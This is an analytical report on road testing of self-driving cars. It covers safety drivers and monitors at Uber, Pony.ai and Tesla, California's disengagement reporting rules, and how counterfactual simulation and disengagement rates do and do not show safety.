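Investigators found that the street was considerably brighter than it looks in the dashcam video, where Herzberg becomes visible only about 2 seconds before impact. In a police test under the same lighting, an officer in the SUV could see a similarly dressed colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. The test shows that Herzberg was visible, but not when an ordinary driver would have noticed her, because the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew where to look.

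### One operator instead of two

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over, and the other recorded events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver and replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet, which let it run more cars with the same staff. Fortune reported that Cruise still used two people in each car.

The change gave the driver a reason to look away from the road and removed the person most likely to notice if she did. A colleague in the next seat, even one busy with a laptop, would make it much harder to watch television for 39 minutes.

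Uber could have discovered the problem from its operator-facing cameras, but it rarely reviewed the video, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, these reviews caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the rest. The operator in Tempe had a clean disciplinary record and had received a performance award a few months earlier. She had driven the test loop 73 times in automated mode, about 820 miles, so she was used to monitoring uneventful drives.

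The NTSB concluded that Uber had an inadequate safety culture. Its self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager solely responsible for the risks of road testing. It applied its drug-testing policy only sporadically and did not test the operator even after the crash. The NTSB also criticized Arizona for having no process to review companies' safety plans before testing began.

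The operator broke a clear rule, and she failed to stop the car because she wasn't paying attention. But Uber had designed its emergency response to depend on her attention, then made it harder for her to stay attentive. If Uber had dismissed her, the next operator would still have worked alone on the same loop, with the same tablet and a camera that nobody checked.

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two people in each car. A new camera alerted the driver and a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds, and Uber limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on and let its own ADS brake to reduce the force of an unavoidable collision. By the time of the NTSB's report, Uber was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph.

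### A shutdown with nobody at the wheel

The Pony.ai car that crashed in Fremont, California, on October 28, 2021, had nobody in a position to take the wheel, so the crash was not a case of a safety driver reacting too slowly. When NHTSA opened an inquiry into the company's crash reporting, it described the car as operating in "driverless autonomous mode".

The car had just turned right when a rounding error caused a diagnostic check to wrongly shut down the ADS. The car's momentum carried it into the sign less than 2.5 seconds later. Pony.ai updated all three affected vehicles the next day, according to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-016* (2022) it submitted to NHTSA. California suspended the company's driverless testing permit in December, Insurance Journal (2022) reported, and the resulting recall was the first of an automated driving system.

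A safety driver might have prevented the crash. The Uber operator took 3 seconds to respond to an alert on her earlier lap, which would have been too slow. An attentive driver who was watching the turn with hands close to the wheel could have steered within about a second.

Pony.ai's shutdown was a reasonable design for a car with a safety driver, since a system that may have lost its position should hand control to someone who can see the road. Without a driver, the same shutdown left the car with no steering and no way to come to a controlled stop. Before a company takes the driver out, its engineers have to find every point where the software relies on a handover to the driver and replace that handover with a fallback the vehicle can perform itself. A diagnostic check that almost never triggers is easy to miss in such a review, and the one behind this shutdown had been in Pony.ai's software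 since July.

### What good practice requires

In *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Osyk (2019) treat the safety driver and the ADS as one system whose safety the company must demonstrate. They require that the driver be alert enough to respond in time and able to handle the failure, and that the failures be ones a human can realistically catch.

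Uber's operator in Tempe did not meet the first condition. The attendant in Las Vegas was alert but could not easily move the shuttle, so that test did not meet the second. An ADS that brakes so late that the driver has only 0.8 seconds to respond does not meet the third, however good the driver is. To meet it, engineers may have to make a test car brake earlier than the finished product would, which makes the test slightly less realistic but gives the driver more time to respond.

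SAE International's guidance on testing prototypes on public roads (J3018) and a 2019 best practice from AVSC cover how to choose, train and oversee safety drivers. Training matters most for handling a failure once the driver has noticed it. Uber's program was fairly thorough in this respect, though it did not help operators who were not looking at the road. It lasted at least three weeks and included staged emergencies with motorized dummies on a closed course. Operators learned to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot above the brake, which shortens the fourth step of an intervention.

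Oversight addresses that problem more directly, though gaze cameras have limits. If the alert comes after a driver has looked away for three seconds, one who looked down six seconds before a crash has three seconds left to react, which may be just enough. A camera can also miss a driver who is facing the road but thinking about something else. Cameras are probably more useful for deterring inattention and for finding drivers who repeatedly look away before they meet an emergency. A second person in the car helps in a similar way but roughly doubles the staffing cost, so companies have a standing incentive to remove that person.

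Safety drivers may also have to enforce part of the ODD. Uber's software would not engage outside mapped routes, but drivers were responsible for noticing unsuitable weather, such as heavy rain or snow. A distracted driver could therefore fail to notice that conditions were outside the ODD, as well as miss a driving error by the software.

California's 2026 rules define the test driver's task more precisely than before. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the driver must monitor how the steering and brakes are responding, as well as the road and the ADS. A driver watching only the traffic might not notice that the brakes had become weak.

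The DMV does not specify how quickly a driver must act when required to perform the fallback "immediately". A fixed time limit would be hard to set because the available time depends on speed and on the failure, but companies could measure how long their drivers take in staged takeovers and limit test speeds accordingly. Under the new rules, companies must report only takeovers that respond to a system failure, so the regulator may never learn of an early, precautionary intervention.

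Screening drivers is a weaker safeguard, because a clean record is little evidence of how well someone can watch a reliable machine for hours. The NTSB found that the Uber operator's licensing, experience and knowledge of the system played no part in the crash. California's 2018 rules excluded drivers who had more than one point on their license or had been at fault in a collision that caused serious injury or death. The California State Assembly paper mentions a second suspension of Pony.ai's permit, apparently because the company had let people with safety violations work as test drivers.

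The 2026 rules also let the DMV order a company to put a test driver or support staff back in its vehicles under certain conditions, as an alternative to suspending its permit. Such an order will protect people only if the returning drivers meet the same standards of attention, which may be difficult when the system has already driven a long way without them.

### Tesla's safety monitors

When Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, each car carried an employee in the front passenger seat who was supposed to intervene when needed, according to Geo News' *Elon Musk's Tesla robotaxi expanded to Austin without human safety drivers*. Tesla called these employees safety monitors.

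The cars were Model Ys, which have no pedals on the passenger side and a steering wheel that a passenger can reach only from the side. A monitor in the passenger seat could watch the road as closely as a safety driver, and perhaps order the car to stop, but could not perform the whole driving task. Stopping is often enough, but not when another vehicle is about to hit the car, or when the car is too close to someone to brake in time and must steer around them. California requires a test driver to sit in the driver's seat, so a monitor in the passenger seat would not meet the state's definition.

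It is unclear which controls the monitors had or how often they used them, so their record is hard to interpret. If they seldom intervened, the ADS may have driven well, or the monitors may have lacked the means or the time to act.

Tesla tested cars in Austin with nobody in the front seats in December 2025 and gave its first passenger rides without a monitor on January 22, 2026. At first, only a few cars ran without monitors, alongside a larger fleet that still had them. A passenger's video showed another car following the robotaxi. Hurd (2026) concluded in *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’ Are Accompanied by Cars* that Tesla had moved the monitors into chase cars, but BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* noted that nobody had officially confirmed the second car's purpose.

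Anyone in the chase car who was there to intervene had a harder job than a monitor in the robotaxi. The robotaxi would block part of their view of the road ahead, and they would have to send any command over a wireless link. At 30 mph, a car travels 44 feet during each second of delay. The people in the chase car could help a stuck car or record a mistake, but they would rarely be able to prevent a collision with a pedestrian.

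Hurd also describes a change in how Tesla's consumer software, Full Self-Driving, handles certain errors. It used to hand control to the driver immediately, but now it keeps trying to recover. This happened twice on a drive from Los Angeles to New York, and the software recovered both times. A successful recovery spares the driver an abrupt handover, but a failed one leaves the driver less time to act. Drivers who repeatedly see the software recover may also learn to wait instead of taking over.

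Tesla appears to have since removed the monitors from its Austin fleet, according to a tentative August 20 report, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026). On September 3, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven more than one million miles unsupervised, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*).

Tesla's first Robotaxi Safety Report listed 608,130 miles with no safety monitor in Dallas by October 18, second only to Austin, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). The figures are Tesla's own, and the January rides show that "no safety monitor" can mean only that no monitor was in the car. The mileage alone therefore does not rule out supervision from elsewhere.

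No one inside Tesla's newest vehicle, the two-seat Cybercab, can take over the driving, because it has no steering wheel or pedals. It has carried the public in Austin since September 2026 and in Dallas since November 19, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). By November 17, Cybercabs made up just over half of the 1,507 Tesla vehicles registered for driverless operation in Texas, though a registered car may not be carrying passengers.

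In California, by contrast, every car in Tesla's ride service still has a human safety driver, and the state treats the service like a chauffeured car company, as Teslarati's *Tesla, Zoox, Waymo get clear path for robotaxi airport pickups in California* (2026) reported in December. These drivers can steer and brake, which makes them a much stronger safeguard than the original Austin monitors, but they still have to stay attentive while the software does most of the driving.

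### Is testing safe because a human is present?

Uber's record before Tempe gives this claim some support. From September 2016 to March 2018, its test cars were involved in 37 crashes and other incidents while in automated mode. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car, and in two a pedestrian vandalized it. The test car struck something in only two, a bent post and the parked car. Operators told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, so either the operators or the ADS must usually have handled these encounters.

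The same record shows that a good safety history can provide little reassurance. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe loop about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles. For about the last five months of that period, Uber had only one operator in each car and rarely checked whether that person was watching the road. The crash count would not have shown how much the protection had weakened, because a distracted operator has the same record as an attentive one until the ADS fails to handle a situation and the operator must intervene.

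A safety driver makes an immature prototype much safer, because a system that fails every few miles keeps the driver alert and most of its failures are familiar. The driver still helps when a system seldom fails, but not as much. A company therefore cannot assume that its drivers will protect the public as well with its latest prototype as they did with its first. It needs evidence about the drivers themselves, such as how often they look away, how quickly they take over and how long they work without a break.

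Better drivers also cannot prevent a crash when a failure leaves too little time to react. If a car at 40 mph swerves toward a cyclist half a second away, even the most attentive driver in a well-run program will probably be too late. For such failures, the company has to rely on closed-course testing, lower speeds and independent emergency braking, as it would with no safety driver in the car.

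## What counts as a disengagement

Until April 2026, a safety driver's takeover in California entered the public record only if the company testing the car classified it as a disengagement. The legal definition left so much room for judgment that a company could count either one or four disengagements in the same day of driving.

### The legal definition

Section 227.50 of Title 13 of the California Code of Regulations, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, defined a disengagement. A company had to report a switch out of automated mode "when a failure of the autonomous technology is detected" or when "the safe operation ..." the test driver to switch off the ADS and take immediate manual control. For driverless test cars, a deactivation counted if the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required it.

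The rule that companies reported under is section 227.50, though some official pages call it 227.56. The California DMV proposed the new number in April 2025, and its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) describes the change as a simple renumbering. The department's press release *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) then cited 227.56 for the existing requirement, but the department's *Final Statement of Reasons* went back to 227.50.

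Both branches apply only if automated mode ends, so a failure that neither the ADS nor the driver detects is not a disengagement, however dangerous it is. A false alarm, such as the one that shut down Pony.ai's software in Fremont, probably counts as one because the software treated it as a failure.

The word "requires" is harder to interpret, because a takeover can seem necessary to the driver but turn out not to have been. The definition leaves unclear whether to rely on the driver's judgment at the time or on later analysis.

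The California DMV has described the rule in broader terms than the rule itself uses. The press release refers to takeovers due to a technology failure "or other concern", and in the *Final Statement of Reasons* the DMV wrote that companies had to report any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions".

Companies cannot have followed that reading. In 2019, Waymo reported 110 disengagements in 1.45 million miles, or one every 13,182 miles, according to *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*. At an average of 25 mph, that is one every 527 hours of driving. Waymo's drivers must have switched the system off far more often than that, for example at the end of a shift.

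### Who ends automated driving, and why

Researchers usually classify disengagements by whether the system or the driver started them. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, call the two types automatic and manual. In an automatic, or system-initiated, disengagement, the ADS detects an actual or potential failure and alerts the driver to take over. Typical reasons are bad sensor readings, map errors and lost communications. In a manual, or driver-initiated, disengagement, the driver takes over without being prompted, perhaps because of a reckless motorist, a construction site or discomfort with how the car is driving.

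The number of system-initiated disengagements depends partly on how uncertain the ADS must be before it hands over control, a threshold that engineers set. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that this threshold may change. A company that raised it would report fewer disengagements even if its software drove no better.

A takeover is necessary if the car would otherwise have crashed, broken a traffic law or put someone in danger. It is precautionary if the driver took over in case one of these things happened. The driver usually can't tell whether a takeover was necessary or precautionary.

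Disengagements can also be planned. A driver may switch the ADS off at the end of a route or as part of a staged exercise, and the ADS may hand over control at the edge of its map. The California DMV's *Express Terms* (2025), draft rules the department later revised, would have exempted expected disengagements from reporting if they occurred in a planned test or at the geographic boundary of the ODD. A driver who took over because of another ODD limit, such as heavy rain or roadworks, would still have had to report it, under a separate category for avoiding an ODD exit.

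### Remote questions and stops in the lane

A car's request for advice from a remote assistant is not a disengagement, because the ADS stays in automated mode while it drives or waits. Even the wrong answer that sent a Waymo past a school bus in Austin would not have counted as a disengagement in a California test. A remote driver's takeover is different because it ends automated driving. The former rule listed a "remote operator" among the parties that could initiate a disengagement.

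A car can also stop in a traffic lane without disengaging. The California DMV observed in 2025 that a driverless car's ADS can stay engaged while the car is immobilized, and that a remote assistant often gets the car moving again. Companies did not have to report these stops. With a safety driver aboard, the same stop would often become a disengagement because the driver would take the wheel to clear the lane.

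The 2026 rules cover some of this gap by requiring reports of "vehicle immobilizations". The California State Assembly paper defines these as cases where a driverless car has stopped in an active lane, cannot continue, and must be either retrieved or driven by a human, on the spot or remotely. A car that blocks a lane for ten minutes until an assistant's answer lets it continue still does not count.

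According to the California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, companies told the agency that disengagements, immobilizations and system failures all describe essentially the same event, a vehicle reaching a minimal risk condition. That is roughly true of a driverless car that detects a fault, stops in its lane and has to wait for someone to collect it, but it poorly describes testing with a safety driver, who can take over from a working system and drive on without stopping.

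### Six events on one test day

Under the broad reading, every deactivation of automated mode during testing counts as a disengagement. Under the narrow reading, a deactivation counts only if the automated driving system detected a failure or if later analysis shows that the safety driver's takeover prevented danger.

| Time | Event | Did automated mode end? | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
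| 9:10 am | The lidar fails, and the ADS alerts the driver to take over | Yes | Counts | Counts |
| 10:25 am | A cyclist wobbles and the driver brakes, though the ADS had already begun to slow down | Yes | Counts | Does not count |
| 11:40 am | The driver takes over 200 yards before roadworks that are outside the ODD | Yes | Counts | Does not count |
| 2:00 pm | The car asks a remote assistant whether it may pass a parked truck, and then passes it | No | Does not count | Does not count |
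| 3:15 pm | The car passes within inches of a pedestrian while the driver is looking in the mirror | No | Does not count | Does not count |
| 4:30 pm | The driver switches off the ADS at the depot | Yes | Counts | Does not count |
| | Total | | 4 | 1 |
| | Miles per disengagement | | 50 | 200 |

The car drives the same 200 miles in both columns, but the narrow reading makes it look four times as good. Under the DMV's 2025 draft, the sensor fault, the nervous takeover and the roadworks would have counted but the end of the test would have been exempt, giving a third rate of one disengagement every 67 miles.

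The roadworks takeover is hard to classify under the old definition. A company could argue that safety did not yet require a takeover, because the ADS was working and nothing dangerous had happened. But someone had to take over before the car left its ODD. Counting this event would raise the narrow total to two and halve the published mileage per disengagement to 100.

Under the broad reading, even a perfect car would score only 200 miles per disengagement if its driver switched it off once a day after 200 miles.

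The near miss put the pedestrian in more danger than anyone else faced that day, but neither count includes it. If the driver had been watching the road and had braked, the narrow count would have risen from one to two and the broad count from four to five, so better work by the driver would have worsened the company's published rate.

### Deciding afterward by simulation

Companies that applied the narrow reading had to judge whether a takeover had been necessary. Waymo, and Google before it, used counterfactual simulation, which replays the event to estimate what would have happened if the driver had not acted. Consumer Watchdog's *Look What's Making Self-Driving Cars Freak Out* quotes Waymo's explanation that the simulator predicts how its own car would have behaved and how nearby pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles would have behaved and where they would have been.

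For the cyclist in the example, engineers would replay the recording from 10:25 in simulation and let the ADS keep control from the moment the driver braked. If the simulated car slowed down and left enough room, the company could conclude that safe operation had not required the takeover and leave it out of its report. If the simulated car hit the cyclist or passed too close, the company would have to report the takeover.

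According to Dixit and colleagues, Google's first report included only the 69 manual disengagements that Google considered necessary for safe operation. In simulation, 13 of these would have ended in a collision. Google classed the other 56 as safety-critical because the car had to perceive a traffic light properly, yield to a pedestrian or cyclist, or avoid a traffic violation.

Google's cars covered 424,331 miles in that period, so the company reported one manual disengagement about every 6,150 miles. Its drivers were told to take over whenever they felt it necessary, including for ride comfort, so the report probably omits many takeovers.

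There is a good case for filtering takeovers this way. Without the filter, a company that tells its drivers to act early would look worse than one that lets them wait until the last moment, even though the public would be safer if every company told its drivers to act early. The simulation also gives engineers more information than the takeover alone, because it shows whether the car would probably have collided or missed by a comfortable margin.

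But the result of a replay depends on how the simulated people behave. If the real cyclist steered away when the test car braked, the recording cannot show where the cyclist would have gone if the car had not braked. Engineers have to model that, and an optimistic model will make some necessary takeovers look unnecessary. A replay can also repeat the ADS's mistakes. If it rebuilds the street from the objects the ADS detected, it will leave out any pedestrian the ADS missed, and the simulated car will drive through the space where the pedestrian was. Engineers can reduce this risk by checking the raw camera and lidar data.

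The company also runs the simulation itself, and its annual report included only the events that remained. The report did not have to list the takeovers the company had discarded or describe the simulator it had used to discard them.

In 2025, the California DMV proposed to stop companies from choosing which disengagements to report. Its draft required them to report disengagements "irrespective of the results of simulations", including any takeover that a test driver considered appropriate. Reports would have included takeovers by nervous drivers, and readers would have decided how much those mattered. The department dropped the proposal before it finished the 2026 rules.

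### Who started the reported disengagements

Researchers have used these reports to study why automated driving ends. Dixit and colleagues used the first set, which covered 460,097 miles from September 2014 to November 2015. Google drove 92% of those miles. Tesla reported no disengagements and gave no further data.

Only Google and Mercedes-Benz separated automatic from manual disengagements, so these reports don't show what share drivers initiated across the industry. Dixit and colleagues found that the two kinds rose and fell together from month to month, with a correlation of 0.73. They attributed this mainly to trust, reasoning that drivers take over more quickly when their car often disengages on its own.

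That explanation is plausible, but a bad software release or a month on harder streets could also increase both kinds at once. The correlation also appears to pool both companies' months, and if it does, much of it may reflect the gap between their rates. Google averaged roughly 1.1 disengagements per 1,000 miles and Mercedes-Benz 980.

Later reports had to name the party that started each disengagement. This helps, but the driver's share is still unreliable, because companies could remove driver-initiated takeovers after a simulation, while a detected failure counted whether or not it had put anyone at risk. Suppose a company has 100 detected failures and 100 driver-initiated takeovers, and removes 80 of the takeovers after simulating them. It reports 120 disengagements, and the driver's share falls from 50% to 17%.

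Boggs and colleagues also stressed the need to separate the two kinds. Their study covered 159,840 disengagements and 124 crashes, according to the literature review in *Mixed-Effects Model to Assess the Effect of Disengagements on Speed*. They found that the technology's maturity and triggers such as hardware and software problems affected the likelihood of a disengagement. According to the same review, Favarò and colleagues tracked how often disengagements occurred and how far cars drove before one.

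The Boggs dataset is thirty times the size of an earlier database, which held 5,326 entries from September 2014 to January 2017, according to *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California*. More testing explains part of the difference, but a few companies that reported nearly every deactivation could also have filed most of the entries. If so, a study that pools all the entries mainly describes the companies with the broadest definition of a disengagement.

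### What the causes appear to be

In *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2018) attributed 64% of disengagements to the machine-learning systems that perceive the surroundings and control the car. Their data covered 144 vehicles, 1,116,605 miles and 5,328 disengagements, a large sample for its time.

*Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* classifies 61 of Waymo's 110 disengagements in 2019, or 55%, under perception. Its examples include failures to detect an object, but also wrong predictions of what other road users would do and adverse weather. Prediction is a separate stage from perception, and rain is a condition outside the car that may or may not make perception fail. The 55% and the 64% therefore measure different things, and neither measures perception alone.

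Roadworks and weather seem to account for very few disengagements. Dixit and colleagues list the following causes for the events for which Google and Mercedes-Benz gave exact reaction times.

| Reported cause | Disengagements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | 652 | 96.2% |
| Other road users | 11 | 1.6% |
| Adverse weather | 10 | 1.5% |
| Construction zones | 5 | 0.7% |

These shares don't measure how often each problem occurs on the road. The rule defined reaction time as the delay after an alert, so the sample favors disengagements in which the ADS issued an alert. When a driver sees cones and takes over unprompted, there is no reaction time to record. The figures also don't include the number of roadworks the cars encountered.

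The categories also overlap. If an ADS disengages because it fails to recognize a line of cones, the event could be labeled "construction zone" for where it happened or "system failure" for what went wrong. In their wider breakdown, Dixit and colleagues list driver-initiated disengagements as a cause alongside system failure, although "driver-initiated" describes who acted, not why. Measuring how often the software fails because of roadworks requires both the location and the cause of every disengagement, but a single label gives only one of them.

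### What the descriptions leave out

The former rule required companies to describe the facts behind each disengagement in enough detail for a non-technical person to understand the circumstances. It did not require an engineering diagnosis. Some companies gave very little of either. In one 2019 entry, Nullmax blamed "too big rain", while Valeo cited construction zones and Mercedes-Benz cited sun glare.

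Sinha, Chand and colleagues (2021), in *Crash and disengagement data of autonomous vehicles on public roads in California*, converted the 2014–2019 reports into a consistent dataset by hand. Zhang, Yang and Zhou (2021), in *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline*, adapted a pre-trained language model to extract causes and effects from the 2014–2020 reports.

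Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied k-means clustering to the 2023 reports. The method converts each description into numbers and groups similar ones together. Ward then assigned a cause to each group by hand. This makes thousands of entries manageable, but similar wording does not always mean a similar fault. If one company writes "planning discrepancy" for every late lane change and another describes each in full, the software may put identical errors in different groups. It may also group two different errors together because a company used the same stock phrase for both.

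Better text analysis cannot recover information that a company never wrote down. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) matched disengagement reports from 2015 to 2019 with crash records and found 41 disengagements involved in crashes. None of the stated causes was a perception, hardware or software problem. That could mean the ADS was not at fault in any of the 41, or that companies described what another driver did and left out how their own software had responded. For some takeovers blamed on reckless road users, the records did not make clear whether the operator or the ADS had acted.

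The same study found that some disengagements in the crash reports were missing from the annual disengagement reports. Companies are least likely to overlook crashes, so the omissions raise doubts about how completely they recorded less conspicuous disengagements. Companies may have left out some takeovers just before a crash because they decided these were not necessary for safety and so did not meet the definition of a disengagement.

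*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* concludes that the DMV's data are not enough to identify the underlying cause of a failure, though access to the test logs could make this possible. For example, the label "construction zone" fits both an ADS that missed a cone and one that detected the cone but planned a path past it anyway, while the logs would show which fault occurred.

The DMV's 2025 draft would have helped by replacing free-text descriptions with fixed lists. Companies would have chosen a primary cause and any secondary cause from options that separated perception from prediction and planning. They would also have reported the software version and the coordinates of each disengagement. A researcher could then have counted the planning errors near roadworks and checked whether a new release reduced them. An outsider would still have needed the logs to check whether the company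 had chosen the right labels.

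## What a disengagement rate can and cannot prove

A company that reports fewer disengagements per mile than last year, or fewer than a competitor, appears to have the safer system. Anyone who draws that conclusion is making three assumptions:

- Disengagements mark failures of the ADS, and dangerous failures lead to disengagements.
- The failures would have caused crashes if the safety driver had not taken over.
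- The roads and traffic in testing resemble those the system will meet in service.

If all three were true, a lower disengagement rate would mean fewer crashes once the safety driver left the car. Each is partly true, so the rate carries some information but often isn't evidence of safety.

### From disengagements to crashes

Over any stretch of test driving, the number of crashes to expect from the ADS without a safety driver is

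C = D × p + U

where D is the number of disengagements, p is the average chance that each would otherwise have ended in a crash, and U is the number of crashes to expect from failures that nobody catches in time. The published rate contains only D and the mileage. The figures below are made up, and each is for a million test miles.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagements (D) | 100 | 10 |
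| Chance that each would have ended in a crash (p) | 1% | 30% |
| Crashes the drivers prevented (D × p) | 1 | 3 |
| Crashes from uncaught failures (U) | 1 | 2 |
| Crashes without a driver (C) | 2 | 5 |

Company B's disengagement rate is ten times lower, but without a driver its system would crash two and a half times as often. This could happen if Company B's drivers take over only in emergencies, so that each takeover is more serious and more of them come too late.

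U cannot be negative, so a company that knew D and p could calculate the minimum crash rate to expect from its system, D × p. If that minimum were well above the human crash rate, the system would not be ready to drive alone. A low D × p is much weaker evidence that the system is ready. Most uncaught failures end harmlessly, for example because the crosswalk happened to be empty, so a test can end without a crash even when such failures are common.

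### Takeovers without a failure

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes more than 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix, almost all of them in 2019 with a trained operator at the wheel. The researchers, all Waymo employees, count every switch out of automated mode as a disengagement and write that only a tiny fraction of disengagements were related to safety.

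California's narrower definition removed most routine switches, but some takeovers have no clear cause even after engineers study them. *DRARL* (2025), which proposes a way to retrain driving software on situations where people took over, analyzes 2,843 disengagements and allows for "casual" ones that happen for no reason. In its simulations of casual disengagements, a cyclist speeds up slightly near an intersection or a neighboring car moves a little to one side. Engineers who treated these as failures would retrain software that had driven acceptably.

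Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, call unnecessary takeovers false positives in the disengagement data. A driver may take over because they don't trust the car with an unfamiliar traffic pattern, or because the ride is uncomfortable. False negatives are dangerous situations that neither the ADS nor the driver recognizes and that end harmlessly by luck. A company could allow for both kinds of error if they stayed constant, but drivers become less watchful as the system improves, so the share of failures that gets recorded also changes.

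Earlier studies that Ward reviews found that system-initiated disengagements became rarer as companies accumulated miles, while driver-initiated ones stayed frequent. Their explanation was that drivers still did not trust the cars. Another possible explanation is that engineers had fixed most of the failures the software could detect, leaving those that only a person would notice. The remaining takeovers would be mostly harmless under the first explanation but the most dangerous in the record under the second, and a disengagement count cannot show which is correct.

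A year without accidents does not show that the takeovers were unnecessary. IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* reports that nine companies recorded 2,578 failures in California in 2016, none of which resulted in an accident. That is good evidence about what happens when a safety driver takes over, but not about what the cars would have done otherwise.

### Replaying takeovers in Phoenix

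Counterfactual simulation is the main way to estimate p. Schwall and colleagues give a fuller account of it than the companies' reports to California did. For each disengagement, Waymo's engineers took up to four steps:

1. They restarted the software version that had been driving, gave it the car's position, speed and recorded sensor data from just before the takeover, and let it drive on for a few seconds.
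2. They checked whether the simulated car ever occupied the same space as another road user's recorded path.
3. If it did, they replaced that road user's recorded path with one from a model of how people avoid collisions, which sets how soon a person responds and how hard they brake or swerve.
4. If the two still overlapped, they counted a contact and estimated its severity from the speed, the angle and what the car had hit.

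The third step prevents some unrealistic results. Suppose the ADS slows for a pedestrian on the sidewalk, but the operator sees that the pedestrian is not going to cross, takes over and drives on. The car behind has no need to brake. Without the third step, the simulated Waymo would slow down in the replay and the recorded car would hit it from behind, although a real driver would probably have braked.

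The replays produced a contact in 27 disengagements. Waymo's cars also had 20 actual contacts, one of them with no operator aboard, for a total of 47. Two of the actual contacts would have been worse without a takeover, so the study lists them by their simulated outcome and reports 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts. None of the 47 was likely to cause life-threatening injuries. Eight were severe enough to set off an airbag in at least one vehicle, five of them in simulation.

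More than 99.9% of disengagements produced no simulated contact. Since the 27 simulated contacts came from less than 0.1% of disengagements, Waymo's operators must have ended automated driving more than 27,000 times. In the formula, D was over 27,000 and D × p was 27. Another 20 contacts actually happened, and the disengagement count alone would have given almost no idea of the total of 47.

The actual and simulated contacts were also of different types. In 14 of the 18 actual contacts, another vehicle hit the back of the Waymo, usually at low speed, which a safety driver can do little to prevent. Of the 29 simulated contacts, 23 involved vehicles turning, crossing or changing lanes, where braking early or giving way can prevent a collision. A study of actual crashes during testing would therefore have missed most of the situations in which safety drivers made a difference.

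In Google's first report to California, 19% of takeovers (13 of 69) were near-collisions, compared with less than 0.1% in Phoenix. Most of that gap exists because Google had already excluded routine takeovers from its count. Readers therefore can't tell from the number of disengagements alone what share were near-collisions.

### How other people would have behaved

A replay can reproduce the company's own software closely, but what everyone else would have done is a guess. Schwall and colleagues used models that give a single response to each situation, although real people's responses vary. The researchers acknowledge that some of their simulated collisions might not have happened in reality, and that some harmless replays might have been collisions if the other person had been distracted.

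The number of collisions that takeovers are estimated to have prevented can depend heavily on the response time assumed for other drivers. Suppose the ADS would have braked hard at 30 mph with another car 15 meters behind at the same speed, and both cars can brake equally well. A following driver who responds in 1 second travels 13.4 meters before braking and stops with 1.6 meters to spare, but one who takes 1.5 seconds travels 20 meters and hits the test car. If one driver in twenty is that slow, about five of 100 such events would have ended in a collision without the takeover, but a simulation with a fixed 1-second response time would produce none.

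The order of the steps adds another bias. Waymo applied its models of human behavior only after the recorded paths had overlapped, so the models could remove contacts but not add them. For example, another driver might drift toward the test car, then steer away after the operator takes over and sounds the horn. The replay keeps that driver's recorded steering, so it finds no overlap and counts no contact, even though the driver might have kept drifting without the horn.

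Some of Waymo's assumptions were unfavorable to the company. In one simulated contact, a car was coming the wrong way down the Waymo's lane late at night. In the replay, the Waymo braked to a stop, and the other car hit it at 29 mph. The researchers assumed the other driver was badly impaired or fatigued and would not have swerved. If they had modeled an alert driver, this contact might not have been in the count.

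Assigning a probability to each outcome would be better than choosing one response, as Schwall and colleagues suggest. For the 100 takeovers in the braking example, a company would then report five expected contacts instead of zero. It would also help if companies published how the total changes when they make other drivers slower, so that outsiders could judge how much a good result depends on the model.

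Even with these weaknesses, simulated contacts are much closer to a measure of safety than disengagements are. They also help engineers find specific behaviors to change. In four Phoenix replays from one year, a car tried to pass the Waymo on the right as the Waymo slowed for a right turn, and the Waymo turned into the car's path. Engineers can change that behavior and test the new version against the recordings.

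### Nuro's two years

Nuro, which supplies automated driving technology to Uber, reported 103 disengagements in 210,544 miles in California in 2024 and 244 in 157,561 miles in 2025. The figures come from Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, a press release by a campaign group that opposes Uber's robotaxi plans. The average distance between disengagements fell from 2,044 miles to 646.

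To check whether chance could explain the fall, one can treat disengagements as independent events that occur at a steady average rate. A count of x events then has a 95% range of about x ± 1.96 × √x.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagements | 103 | 244 |
| 95% range for the count | 83 to 123 | 213 to 275 |
| Miles driven | 210,544 | 157,561 |
| Miles per disengagement | 2,044 | 646 |
| 95% range for miles per disengagement | 1,710 to 2,530 | 570 to 740 |

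The ranges are far apart. If the underlying rate had been the same in both years, about 149 of Nuro's 347 disengagements would have happened in 2025. The actual number was 244, more than ten standard deviations above that. Disengagements are not independent, since one bad software release or one awkward intersection can cause several. But even if they came in groups of five, the difference would be more than four standard deviations, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

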